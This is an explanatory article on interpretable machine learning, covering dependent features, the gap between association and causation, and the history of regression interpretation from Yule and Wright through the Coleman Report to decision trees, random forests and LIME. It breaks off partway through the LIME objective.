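# Interpretable machine learning: a brief history, and the problems of dependent features and causal interpretation

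## What does it mean to interpret a machine learning model?

Interpretable machine learning, also known as explainable AI, is the study of how to describe what a machine learning model does, and why, in terms people can understand. It has roots in early nineteenth-century regression analysis and became a busy research field around 2015, as accurate but hard-to-understand models spread through industry and science. The field has faced two problems throughout its history. A model's inputs usually contain overlapping information, which makes it hard to tell which of them a prediction depends on. People also readily mistake an explanation of a model for a statement about causes in the world.

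### Models, features and errors

Most of the field concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples with known answers. Each example has features (the input variables) and a target (the outcome to predict). *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) uses records of students at Portuguese schools. The features include age, parents' education and the grade in Portuguese, and the target is the grade in mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 20.

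The algorithm uses such examples to produce a fitted model, written f(x), which is a function that takes the feature values x of one case and returns a prediction. A loss function measures the gap between the prediction and the true answer, often as the squared difference, and the average loss over many cases is the model's prediction error. Practitioners measure this error on test data, cases that the algorithm did not use during training, because a model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

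A low test error shows that a model predicts well, but not how it makes its predictions. The *Introduction* to Christoph Molnar's online book on the subject describes an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and a whale detector that relied on artifacts in the audio files. Neither flaw lowered performance on the test data, presumably because the test data contained the same snow and artifacts.

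### Kinds of interpretation

Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, count this among the field's open problems because researchers can't score an explanation against a known correct one, as they can a prediction. *Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's book, offers two informal definitions: how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, and how consistently a person can predict the model's result. "Cause" here means whatever made the model produce its output, which is easy to confuse with whatever produced the outcome in the world. *GFGE* (2026) defines a model's interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the structures or mechanisms that bear on a given question. The paper treats causal validity as a separate property that needs its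 own evaluation.

Some models need no further tool, because people can read their parts. These are inherently interpretable models, such as short rule lists, small decision trees and simple linear equations. Freiesleben and colleagues fit one to the school data, using the Portuguese grade alone:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Both fitted numbers can be interpreted. A student with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, has a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46, and each further point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction. The same team then trained a three-layer neural network on all the available features, and the mean squared error on test data fell from 16.0 to 8.9, although the comparison is not like for like because the network had many more features. The network's internal weights can't be interpreted in the same way, because a large weight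 may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

To learn how a model like that behaves, an analyst computes a description of it after training, called a post hoc explanation. Many post hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. *Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's book, describes the procedure they share. The analyst takes a sample of the data, changes something in it, collects the model's predictions for the changed data and aggregates the results. The distinction between reading a model and explaining it afterwards is less clear than the terms suggest. Few people can understand a linear model with hundreds of features by reading its equation. For a linear model, multiplying each coefficient by the feature's difference from its average also yields Shapley values, which most researchers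 classify as post hoc explanations.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction. For example, the model predicts a mathematics grade of 12.35 for a student with 15 in Portuguese. This is 1.89 above the prediction for an average student because the student's Portuguese grade is 2.45 points above average. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across a whole data set.

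Feature effects also differ from feature importance. A feature's effect is how the prediction changes as the feature's value changes, such as the 0.77 points above. Its importance is how much it contributes to the model's predictions or accuracy. An effect has a direction, while importance is an amount that analysts use to rank features. A feature with a steep effect has little importance if its value hardly varies, as with age in a class where everyone is fifteen.

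Feature importance can also be defined in more than one way, so an analyst has to choose a definition before asking which feature matters most. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) describe a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, which predicts daily bicycle rentals over 731 days from weather and calendar features. They rank the features once by how much the error rises when they shuffle a feature's values, and once by how much it rises when they retrain the model without the feature. Both rankings place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records in the top six, but in different orders.

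### Three questions

Much of the disagreement over explanations comes from running together three questions, which the school data can illustrate.

- What does the model do? Would its prediction change if someone typed in a different Portuguese grade and left everything else alone?
- How are the features associated with the outcome? Do students with better Portuguese grades tend to have better mathematics grades?
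- What would happen if someone changed something in the world? Would extra lessons in Portuguese raise a student's mathematics grade?

We can answer the question about the model from f(x) alone. The question about association concerns the data-generating process, which is whatever in the world produced the data, so its answer would be the same if nobody had trained a model. The question about change also concerns the world, but a record of what happened to students may not be enough to answer it, because it does not show what would have happened to the same students under a different curriculum.

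Which question is the right one depends on who is asking. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a loan applicant whom a bank has turned down with a biologist looking for the genes that determine a response to a cancer drug. The applicant needs to know what this particular model does, however odd its reasoning. The biologist has no interest in the particular model, since many others might have fitted the data equally well, and wants to know about the genes. (Which genes determine the response is, strictly, a question about causes, and associations can only narrow the search.)

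In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) built an example in which a model relies on features that carry no information about the target. They drew 20 features and a target at random, all independently of one another, so the best possible model would ignore the features and always predict the average. They then trained a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by those before it. They used the default settings of XGBoost, a popular program, and a small training set. The model overfitted, basing its predictions on chance patterns in the training examples.

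They then measured feature importance in two ways. SHAP, a family of methods that divides a prediction among the features, showed that the model relied on several of them. Permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling one feature's values across cases, showed that none of the features was relevant on test data.

Both results are correct. Changing the value of one of those features would change the model's prediction, and an applicant facing such a model would want to know that. But the features contain no information about the target, so a scientist who reported the SHAP values as a discovery would be reporting noise. It also matters that the error was measured on test data. Shuffling would have raised the error on the training data, because the chance patterns hold there.

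### Dependence between features

In the noise experiment, the features were all independent of each other, which is rarely true of real features. Two features are dependent when the value of one gives information about the value of the other, as in this invented table of 100 students.

| Invented counts | Father has a degree | Father has no degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother has a degree | 20 | 10 | 30 |
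| Mother has no degree | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The four inner cells give the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. For example, both parents have a degree for 20 percent of students. The totals give the marginal distributions, which describe each feature on its own. Here, 30 percent of mothers and 30 percent of fathers have a degree. A conditional distribution describes one feature among the students for whom the other has a given value. Among students whose mother has a degree, 20 of 30 fathers also have one, or 67 percent. Among students whose mother doesn't, 10 of 70 fathers have one, or 14 percent.

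If the two features had been independent, both figures would have been 30 percent, and only 9 students in 100 would have had two parents with degrees. The marginal distributions would have been the same, so an analyst who examines features one at a time cannot see the dependence between them.

Correlation measures only linear dependence, so two variables with zero correlation can still be dependent. For example, a normally distributed variable with mean zero has zero correlation with its square, even though its value completely determines the square.

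When features are dependent, there are also two different questions about association. A feature is unconditionally associated with the outcome if it gives information about the outcome on its own, and conditionally associated if it adds information once the other features are known. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease, who may ask which of them are associated with the disease at all, or whether one of them is worth measuring when the others have already been measured.

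Neither kind of association implies the other. If one feature equals the target and a second is a slightly noisy copy of the first, the copy predicts the target well on its own but adds nothing once the original is known. The reverse happens with two fair coins and a target that equals 1 when they land differently. Neither coin alone helps predict the target, but the two together determine it. The coins are independent, so checking features for dependence would not detect this.

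When features are perfectly dependent, interpreting the model also differs from interpreting the data. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, consider two features that always equal each other and the target. A model can predict the target from the second feature alone, f(x) = x₂, or from the average of both, f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Both models predict perfectly in every case that can occur, but only the second depends on x₁. With x₂ held at 0, moving x₁ from 0 to 2 raises its prediction from 0 to 1. No amount of data from this process can show which model treats x₁ correctly, because x₁ and x₂ never differ.

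### Association and cause

A feature can be associated with an outcome because it causes the outcome, as when a genetic mutation raises the risk of a disease. The outcome can also cause the feature, as when a disease causes symptoms, or a third variable, called a confounder, can cause both. According to *Feature salience* (2026), a model can use all three kinds of association equally well for prediction, but neither ordinary models nor the methods that attribute their predictions to features can distinguish between them.

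Researchers draw such arrangements as causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl give an example from weather forecasting. Today's weather influences tomorrow's, but suppose a model has no record of today's weather and knows only whether the ground is wet. The graph is:

wet ground ← today's weather → tomorrow's weather

Wet ground is useful for predicting tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's. It does not cause tomorrow's weather. Today's weather is the confounder that affects both, and it is missing from the model.

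An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the system, for instance by soaking the ground with a hose. The notation do(X = x) distinguishes this from observing that X has the value x. In the graph, intervening on wet ground deletes the arrow into it and leaves the rest unchanged. The arrow is deleted because the hose, not the weather, now determines whether the ground is wet.

An extreme version with invented numbers shows how far seeing and doing can diverge. Suppose the chance of rain today is 30 percent, the ground gets wet exactly when it rains, and tomorrow's weather always matches today's. Someone who sees wet ground can then be certain of rain tomorrow. Someone who hoses the ground without looking at the sky has learned nothing, and the chance of rain tomorrow is still 30 percent. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof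 of the general case. When a common cause with probability p fully determines both X and Y,

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = p.

A model trained on data in which wet ground is often followed by rain the next day would also predict rain after someone hosed the ground. "Wet ground raises the prediction" would accurately explain the model, and "wet ground goes with rain the next day" would accurately describe the data, but hosing the ground would not cause rain.

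In this example, adding today's weather as a feature would prevent this mistake, because wet ground adds nothing to the forecast once today's weather is known. But conditional association does not reveal causes in general, as Raskutti and colleagues show with a chain in which one variable affects the outcome only through another. For example, a drug that prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure adds nothing to the prediction of a model that also contains the patient's blood pressure during treatment, but withdrawing the drug would still lead to more strokes.

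Raskutti and colleagues prove that when a feature's value is assigned at random, the feature has an unconditional association with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect on it. The proof also requires that every value of interest can occur, and that a case assigned a value has the outcome that setting that value would produce. If we tossed a coin each day to decide whether to soak the ground or keep it dry under a cover, wet ground would no longer predict rain. Most machine learning data sets lack this random assignment, and Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that without further assumptions, a model's explanation can reveal only associations in the world.

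## How were regression models interpreted before machine learning?

Statisticians ran into both problems in the 1890s, when they began to apply linear regression to heredity and poverty. A linear regression predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of features:

predicted y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The weights b₁, b₂ and so on are called coefficients. If two cases differ by one unit in x₁ and have the same values for every other feature, their predictions differ by b₁. This is true of any such equation, but it is harder to determine what we can infer about the world from b₁.

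### Coefficients with and without a theory

In 1805, Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares, the usual method for choosing coefficients. It picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. Legendre wanted to calculate the orbits of comets, and Carl Friedrich Gauss used the method in astronomy and land surveying. Corielli (2025) points out in *George Udny Yule and the Interpretation of Regression Betas* that nobody in those fields had to ask what a coefficient meant. Astronomers had already defined it, for instance as an element of an orbit, and only had to estimate its value from the data.

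Gauss saw that a close fit does not guarantee a good measurement. Thomas Bayes had similarly pointed out in the eighteenth century that averaging many readings does not remove the error of an instrument that always reads too high. Gauss therefore considered only errors that average zero under all conditions of measurement, and showed that the best-fitting coefficients are then good estimates of the true ones. Without that assumption, the equation may still predict well, but its coefficients need not correspond to real quantities.

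Francis Galton compared the heights of parents and children, and interpreted his regression coefficient as the fraction of a parent's deviation from the average that passes to the child. He had no theory of heredity that defined the coefficient in advance. He never had to divide the coefficient between the two parents, because he first scaled up the mother's height and averaged it with the father's.

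Karl Pearson kept the parents separate in 1896 and met dependent features at once. In his example, the outcome is a son's artistic sense, and the features are the mother's artistic sense and the father's chest girth. Pearson supposed that the father's girth has no correlation with the son's artistic sense, but that artistic women tend to marry large men. Suppose, to put invented figures on it, that the mother's artistic sense correlates 0.4 with the son's and 0.5 with the father's girth. If we measure every variable in standard deviations from its average, least squares gives:

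predicted artistic sense of son = 0.53 × mother's artistic sense − 0.27 × father's girth

The father's girth carries no information about the son on its own, yet it has a sizeable negative coefficient. This is because some of the variation in the mothers' artistic sense is correlated with their husbands' girth and is useless for predicting the sons, and subtracting a multiple of the girth removes that part. Pearson described the result as exceptional physique in the father reducing the artistic sense that the son inherits from his mother, but he didn't mean this as a claim about how inheritance works. In 1903 he called his approach "merely a convenient statistical method of expressing the observed facts".

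### Yule on pauperism

English authorities gave poor relief either inside workhouses or outside them, as "out-relief". In 1899, George Udny Yule asked whether out-relief increased pauperism. He compared changes over time across poor-law unions, the groups of parishes that administered relief. UNC's *Replication of Yule's 1899 Analysis* reanalyzes his data for 32 London unions between 1871 and 1881. Changes in out-relief alone account for 35.3 percent of the variance in the changes in pauperism.

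Yule thought an equation with out-relief as its only feature was open to "a double interpretation". Out-relief might act on pauperism directly, or economic and social changes might drive both. He therefore added changes in the age distribution and in other economic and social factors to the equation. He wrote that the coefficient on out-relief then gives the change due to this factor "when all the others are kept constant", and that this very largely excludes the double interpretation.

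Yule had only records of what the unions had done. Nobody had kept anything constant, and he did not explain exactly what keeping the other features constant meant until 1907. In his explanation, now known as the partial regression theorem, out-relief is first predicted from the other features. Pauperism is then regressed on the gap between each union's actual out-relief and the predicted figure. The resulting slope equals the coefficient of out-relief in the full equation.

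A coefficient therefore describes only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict, and it can change when other features are added or removed. As the features become more dependent, this part shrinks, so the estimate rests on less information and becomes less certain. If two features correlate at 0.7, 51 percent of the variance of each is left over (1 − 0.7²), and at 0.9 only 19 percent is.

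In a footnote to his 1899 paper, Yule asked readers, strictly speaking, to read "due to" as "associated with". He was less cautious in his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, first published in 1911. When we call pauperism "due to lax administration", he explained, we presumably mean that it rose as administration became lax, or that it would fall if administration became stricter. The second meaning is a prediction about an intervention. In the textbook's worked example, adjusting for population and the proportion of old people lowers the correlation between changes in pauperism and changes in out-relief only from 0.52 to 0.46. Yule concluded that the correlation appeared to be a true one, as far as he had taken the relevant factors into account.

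Later statisticians have disagreed about how much such a study can establish. Plewis (2018), in *Multiple regression, longitudinal data and welfare in the 19th century*, credits Yule with showing the value of relating changes to changes when drawing causal conclusions. Such a comparison removes lasting differences between districts. David Freedman, who was more critical, treats the pauperism study in *From association to causation* as an early case of using a statistical model to deduce causes from patterns of association, an approach he considered unsuccessful. He preferred the example of John Snow, who combined natural experiments with several other lines of evidence to show that cholera spreads through water.

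### Wright's path diagrams

The geneticist Sewall Wright wanted to know how much heredity and environment each determined the coat patterns of guinea pigs. He could not determine this from correlations alone because, he wrote in 1921, a correlation "gives merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence". He therefore used path analysis, which Dong (2024) dates to 1918 in *Wright's path analysis*. The method starts with a path diagram, an early form of the causal graph. Each arrow has a path coefficient, the fraction of the effect's standard deviation that would remain if only that cause varied.

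Wright used two rules to turn the diagram into equations. When the causes of an effect are independent, the squares of their path coefficients add up to 1. He found the correlation between two variables by multiplying the coefficients along each path that connects them and adding up the products.

In Wright's diagram, each guinea pig's coat had three causes: heredity (h), the environment it shared with its litter (e) and irregularities in development (d). Hence h² + e² + d² = 1. Littermates share parents and an environment, so the correlation between their coats gave another equation. Mendel's laws supplied the coefficients for the steps from parent to offspring. Solving the equations for a randomly mating stock, Wright attributed 42.2 percent of the variation to heredity and 57.5 percent to development, which leaves about 0.3 percent for the environment.

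These percentages depend on how the arrows are drawn. Dong notes that if the arrow between development and coat pattern ran the other way, h² and e² alone would have to add up to 1. Wright took his arrows from biology, since path analysis could not infer them from correlations. The method attracted little interest at first. Pearson, who still dominated statistics, regarded causation as nothing more than perfect correlation, and social scientists took up path analysis only decades later.

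### The Coleman Report

By then the largest regression study of its day had set off a dispute over how to share credit among dependent features. Congress ordered a survey of educational opportunity in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and two years later the sociologist James Coleman and his colleagues delivered the 737-page report *Equality of Educational Opportunity*. In the version of its data that most researchers use, Hoxby (2016) counts 567,148 students, 44,193 teachers and 3,941 principals in *The Immensity of the Coleman Data Project*, but Viadero (2006) puts the number of teachers at 60,000 in *Race Report's Influence Felt 40 Years Later*.

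Coleman's team found that spending per pupil, laboratories, library books and most other school resources were only weakly related to test scores after accounting for family background and fellow students. Teachers' scores on a short verbal test were an exception. The report's summary concluded that schools have little influence on a child's achievement "that is independent of his background and general social context".

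The team measured a factor's strength by the share of the variance in test scores that it explained. According to the economist Eric Hanushek in Education Next's *What Matters for Student Achievement* (2016), the analysts first entered family background into the equation and credited it with all the variance it could explain. They then entered the characteristics of schools and credited them only with the additional variance they explained.

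When features are dependent, this order matters a great deal. Imagine a set of schools in which average test scores correlate 0.6 with family background and 0.5 with school resources, and in which background and resources correlate 0.7 with each other. A feature on its own explains the square of its correlation with the outcome, so background alone explains 36 percent of the variance and resources alone 25 percent. Together they explain

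(0.6² + 0.5² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.19 / 0.51 = 37.25 percent.

The total is far below 36 + 25 because the two features largely carry the same information. The credit each receives depends on which enters the model first.

| Order of entry | Points for background | Points for resources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background first | 36 | 1.25 | 37.25 |
| Resources first | 12.25 | 25 | 37.25 |

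An analyst who entered background into the regression first would report that resources hardly matter, but entering resources first would lead the analyst to report, from the same data, that they are twice as important as background. The equation and its predictions are the same in either order.

### Objections to the report

Bowles and Levin (1968) argued in *The Determinants of Scholastic Achievement* that the data did not support many of the report's findings. They objected that Coleman's team had measured school resources poorly, controlled inadequately for social background and used the wrong statistical techniques for features that depend on one another.

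The measurement problem could be severe. In *Towards an Educational Production Function*, Bowles (1970) later found that teachers' salaries explained only 0.85 percent of the variance in achievement among black twelfth-grade students. Teachers' verbal ability and years of schooling, the two traits most closely related to salary, explained over four times as much. Bowles entered the teacher variables last in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of measure, not the order of entry.

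In *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report* (1968), Glen Cain and Harold Watts thought that the report's critics and defenders were arguing over the wrong quantity, the share of variance explained. A person's height explains more of the variance in weight than sugar consumption does, but that doesn't help someone who wants to lose weight. A policymaker needs to know how much the outcome would change for a given effort or cost. A regression coefficient in suitable units can show this, provided that a sound theory justifies the equation.

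They illustrated the point with an invented world in which the true equation is

achievement = 1 + school quality + 2 × community background + u.

Here u stands for everything else and is unrelated to either feature. School quality, background and u each have a variance of 1. One extra unit of school quality always raises achievement by one unit. Cain and Watts then imagined that the schools had wheels, so that a government could move good schools towards richer or poorer communities. The moves alter nothing but the correlation between school quality and background, yet the variance that school quality explains changes greatly, as their equation implies:

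| Correlation between quality and background | Explained by quality, entered first | Explained by quality, entered last | Effect of one unit of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 1 |
| 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 9.4% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 81.7% | 2.0% | 1 |

If a society's best schools are in its best-off communities, as in the last row, school quality seems almost irrelevant once background has been entered. Moving those schools to poorer communities would still greatly reduce inequality. The variance of achievement is 9.6 when the correlation between school quality and background is 0.9, and 4 when it is −0.5. Cain and Watts warned that an analyst who relies on explained variance risks "declaring a policy feeble simply because historically it was not vigorously applied". In Hanushek's example from the report, the length of the school year hardly differed between schools,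 so it could not explain much of the variance even if extra days would help students a lot.

We know the true equation in the invented world but not in real data, where the coefficients can mislead too. Hoxby points out that educated parents can observe teachers and choose the effective ones, while the survey recorded only crude facts such as years of experience. Parents' education may then track a school's true quality better than the school measures do, in which case a regression attributes the school's contribution to the family. Hoxby's remedy is to find experiments, or accidents of policy that resemble them, in which something other than the family's choice determines the school. Bowles had described the difficulty in 1970 by comparing education researchers with agronomists and meteorologists. Agronomists want to change the harvest and can run experiments. Meteorologists can't experiment,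 but they only want to predict the weather. Education researchers want to change outcomes but have only observational data, as meteorologists do.

### What later studies found

Despite these objections, much of the later evidence supported Coleman's conclusions about resources. About 75 scholars met at Harvard for a year to review the report, and Viadero writes that they found flaws but mostly affirmed its conclusions. Morgan and Jung (2016), in *Still No Effect of Resources, Even in the New Gilded Age?*, repeated the analysis on 8,037 students from 559 public high schools, using a federal survey that followed the students from 2002 to 2012. Spending and related resources had very weak associations with test scores, high school graduation and college entry. Spending did help predict how far students went in higher education, but adjusting for the average family background at each school removed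 half of that association.

This is good evidence that Coleman's weak association was not a fluke of 1960s data. It is weaker evidence about what more money would do, because Morgan and Jung also compared schools that differed in many other ways. Some economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying changes in how states fund schools. Morgan and Jung object that states often changed other things at the same time.

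The popular version of the finding, that schools don't matter, has held up less well. Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Frederick Mosteller, who edited the Harvard group's papers, called it absurd: "Children don't think up algebra on their own." Hanushek reports that in disadvantaged urban schools, a year with a top teacher instead of a very ineffective one adds a full year of learning. Certificates and advanced degrees hardly predict who the top teachers are. Teaching quality also varies mostly within schools, whereas Coleman's team mainly compared schools with each other.

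### Averaging over orders of entry

If the order of entry is arbitrary, an analyst can average each feature's contribution over every order. Richard Lindeman, Peter Merenda and Ruth Gold proposed this in a 1980 statistics textbook. In the example with correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, background receives 24.1 points, the average of 36 and 12.25, and resources receive 13.1, the average of 25 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, the shares add up to the 37.25 points that the features explain together. Three features can be entered in six orders, and ten features in more than 3.6 million.

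The result is a Shapley value, with features as the players and explained variance as the total to share. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that this is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from two games add when the games are combined. Accepting these conditions therefore settles the dispute about order. SHAP later applied the same rule to single predictions.

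The rule still has to divide what the features share. In the example, 12.25 points belong to background alone, 1.25 belong to resources alone, and 23.75 go to whichever comes first. Averaging splits those 23.75 points equally between the two. The justification for an equal split is fairness between players, not any fact about schools.

Wright's path rules show how little the split reveals about causes. In the fitted equation, with all variables in standard deviations, background has a coefficient of 0.49 and resources 0.16. At least three causal accounts fit the same correlations:

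- Family background influences both resources and scores, perhaps because richer areas raise more tax. Raising a school's resources by one standard deviation then raises its scores by 0.16.
- Well-funded schools attract better-educated families to the area. Extra resources then add 0.16 directly and another 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.34 through the families who move in, which makes 0.50.
- Resources have no effect at all. Family background raises scores by 0.6 and resources by 0.7, which produces a correlation of 0.42 between resources and scores, and an unmeasured common cause, such as local enthusiasm for education, produces the remaining 0.08.

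In all three cases, background receives 24.1 points and resources 13.1. A school board deciding whether to spend more would need to know which case is true, but no way of dividing the explained variance can show this.

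## How did interpretability become a field within machine learning?

The regressions in the Coleman dispute also required the analyst to choose the form of the equation before fitting it. If smaller classes help only pupils from poor families, a weighted sum of class size and family income can't show this unless the analyst thinks to add a term for the combination. Statisticians and computer scientists therefore developed algorithms that find such patterns in the data. As these algorithms became more flexible, the fitted models became harder to understand, and interpretability became a research problem of its own.

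### Decision trees

James Morgan and John Sonquist developed the first decision tree algorithm in 1963, according to Rudin, Chen and colleagues (*Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, 2021). A decision tree is a series of questions about single features, such as whether a person earns less than $30,000. Each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. People can work through a small tree by hand. For example, emergency medical crews memorize a tree called START to identify the most serious casualties within seconds (Bau, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2024).

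The best-known algorithm for building trees is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published in 1984. At each step it tries every feature and every threshold, and measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. The usual measure is the Gini impurity,

1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class k. A group with only one class has an impurity of 0, and a group split evenly between two classes has 0.5. CART averages the impurities of the two groups, weighted by their sizes, and chooses the split with the lowest average. Suppose that 40 of 100 borrowers default, and that the algorithm compares two splits:

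| Invented split | Defaults in first group | Defaults in second group | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 40 of 100 | | 0.48 |
| Income below $30,000, or above | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.30 |
| Age below 30, or above | 20 of 40 | 20 of 60 | 0.47 |

CART splits on income and then repeats the search within each group. Once the tree is large, it prunes the branches that contribute little.

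The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each step and never revises an earlier one. This can fail when features matter only in combination. In the earlier example of two coins and a target that equals 1 when they land differently, splitting on either coin alone leaves the impurity at 0.5, so CART's splitting criterion does not favor starting with a coin.

Dependent features cause a different problem. If income and rent carry nearly the same information, the tree splits on whichever separates the borrowers slightly better, and the other may never appear in it. A small change in the data can reverse the choice. Breiman (2001) reports in *Statistical Modeling* that removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same test error.

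Breiman also describes showing a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted how long criminal cases took. One of its splits separated out District N, where delays were longer. On the way out, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The tree showed only that cases in District N took longer, but the judge inferred that the people there were causing the delays.

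### Additive models

Statisticians also loosened regression itself. A linear model that includes age has to raise or lower its prediction by the same amount for every year of life, which is wrong for most outcomes in medicine or criminal justice. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each coefficient with a curve:

predicted y = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum usually gives the logarithm of the odds. To estimate each curve, the algorithm subtracts the other curves' contributions from the outcome and fits a smooth curve to the remainder as a function of one feature. It cycles through the features until the curves stop changing. An analyst can then plot each curve and see, for example, that the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off.

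These models are easy to read because each feature contributes separately, but this also limits what they can represent. No additive model can reproduce the two-coin example. If heads is 1, tails is 0, and b₀ is included in f₁, then the model must satisfy f₁(0) + f₂(0) = 0 and f₁(1) + f₂(1) = 0 when the coins match, so the four terms add up to 0. When the coins differ, it must satisfy f₁(0) + f₂(1) = 1 and f₁(1) + f₂(0) = 1, so the same four terms add up to 2.

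Dependence between features is as troublesome here as in linear regression. If x₁ always equals x₂, we can add any curve to f₁ and subtract it from f₂, which can make their plots look very different without changing the model's predictions.

### Rules from neural networks

Neural networks can represent combinations of features that additive models can't, and they became much easier to train after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the backpropagation algorithm. But a network's individual weights have no meaning on their own. In the 1990s researchers tried to translate trained networks into rules, and in 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published a survey of this work.

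Some methods searched a network's weights for combinations of inputs that would switch on a given unit. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik instead ran a network on many examples and trained a decision tree to reproduce its predictions. Researchers now call a model trained to imitate another a surrogate model. They judge it by its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the original model's, including the wrong ones.

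### The turning point of 2001

By 2001 Breiman, who had helped to invent CART, preferred random forests, which nobody could read. The algorithm grows each tree on a random resample of the data and considers only a random selection of features at each split, and the trees then vote on the prediction. Breiman compared forests with single CART trees on ten data sets, including these four:

| Data set | Test error, single tree | Test error, random forest |
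|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Leo Breiman graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

Breiman's essay divided statistics into two cultures. Data modelers, by his estimate 98 percent of statisticians, assume that some equation generated the data, estimate its coefficients and draw conclusions about nature from them. Algorithmic modelers treat the process that generated the data as unknown and judge a model by its predictions on test data. Breiman objected that the data modelers' conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it poorly.

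He also argued that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30 for a linear regression, and many of the resulting equations typically have errors within 1 percent of the lowest. Which features seem to matter depends on which equation is chosen. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

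His solution to the Occam dilemma was to fit the most accurate model available and then extract information from it. He demonstrated this on records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 features, where predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6 percent. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error of 17.4 percent, and its coefficients suggested that features 7 and 11 were the most important. A regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9 percent, worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest had an error of 12.3 percent, and permutation importance identified features 12 and 17 as the most important. Using either one alone gave an error of 14.3 percent, and using both did no better because they are highly correlated.

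Brad Efron and Persi Diaconis had earlier repeated a feature selection on 500 random resamples of the same records. None of the four features from the original analysis reappeared in more than 60 percent of the resamples. Breiman attributed this to features 12 and 17 repeatedly displacing each other. In a published reply, Efron noted that one or the other appeared in 60 percent of the resamples, hardly more than the 59 percent for feature 19 alone, and asked in what sense any of these features was "important".

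Another respondent, the statistician David Cox, pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. One of his examples was how much cancer there would be in the United States if doctors used 10 percent fewer X-rays. This is a question about an intervention, and a low test error does little to help answer it. Breiman had argued that more accurate models give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. This is plausible for associations, but the wet-ground forecast shows that an accurate prediction need not be based on a cause.

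Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced gradient boosting, the method that XGBoost uses, along with tools for interpreting the resulting trees. One such tool, the partial dependence plot, shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. Friedman described boosted trees as interpretable, although a model could contain hundreds of them, too many for anyone to read. With such tools, a model could be considered interpretable if people could compute a useful description of it, even if they couldn't read its parts.

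### Why the field grew after 2012

Interest remained modest until deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, made opaque models hard to avoid. In 2012 a deep network, AlexNet, won by a wide margin the ImageNet competition for recognizing objects in photographs. A short list of rules about individual pixels would not have been a practical alternative. Molnar and colleagues date the field's takeoff to around 2015, based on Google searches and the number of papers.

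High test accuracy was also proving to be a poor guide to whether a model was sound. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right 94 percent of the time on held-out posts. To find out why, they used a new method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple surrogate model around a single prediction. For a text, it works as follows:

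1. List the words in the text.
2. Make many altered copies, for example 5,000, each with a random selection of words deleted.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its prediction.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded predictions, using at most K words, where K is small enough for a person to take in.

If f is the original model, g the linear one and π(z) the weight of copy z, the last step chooses g to make

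Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

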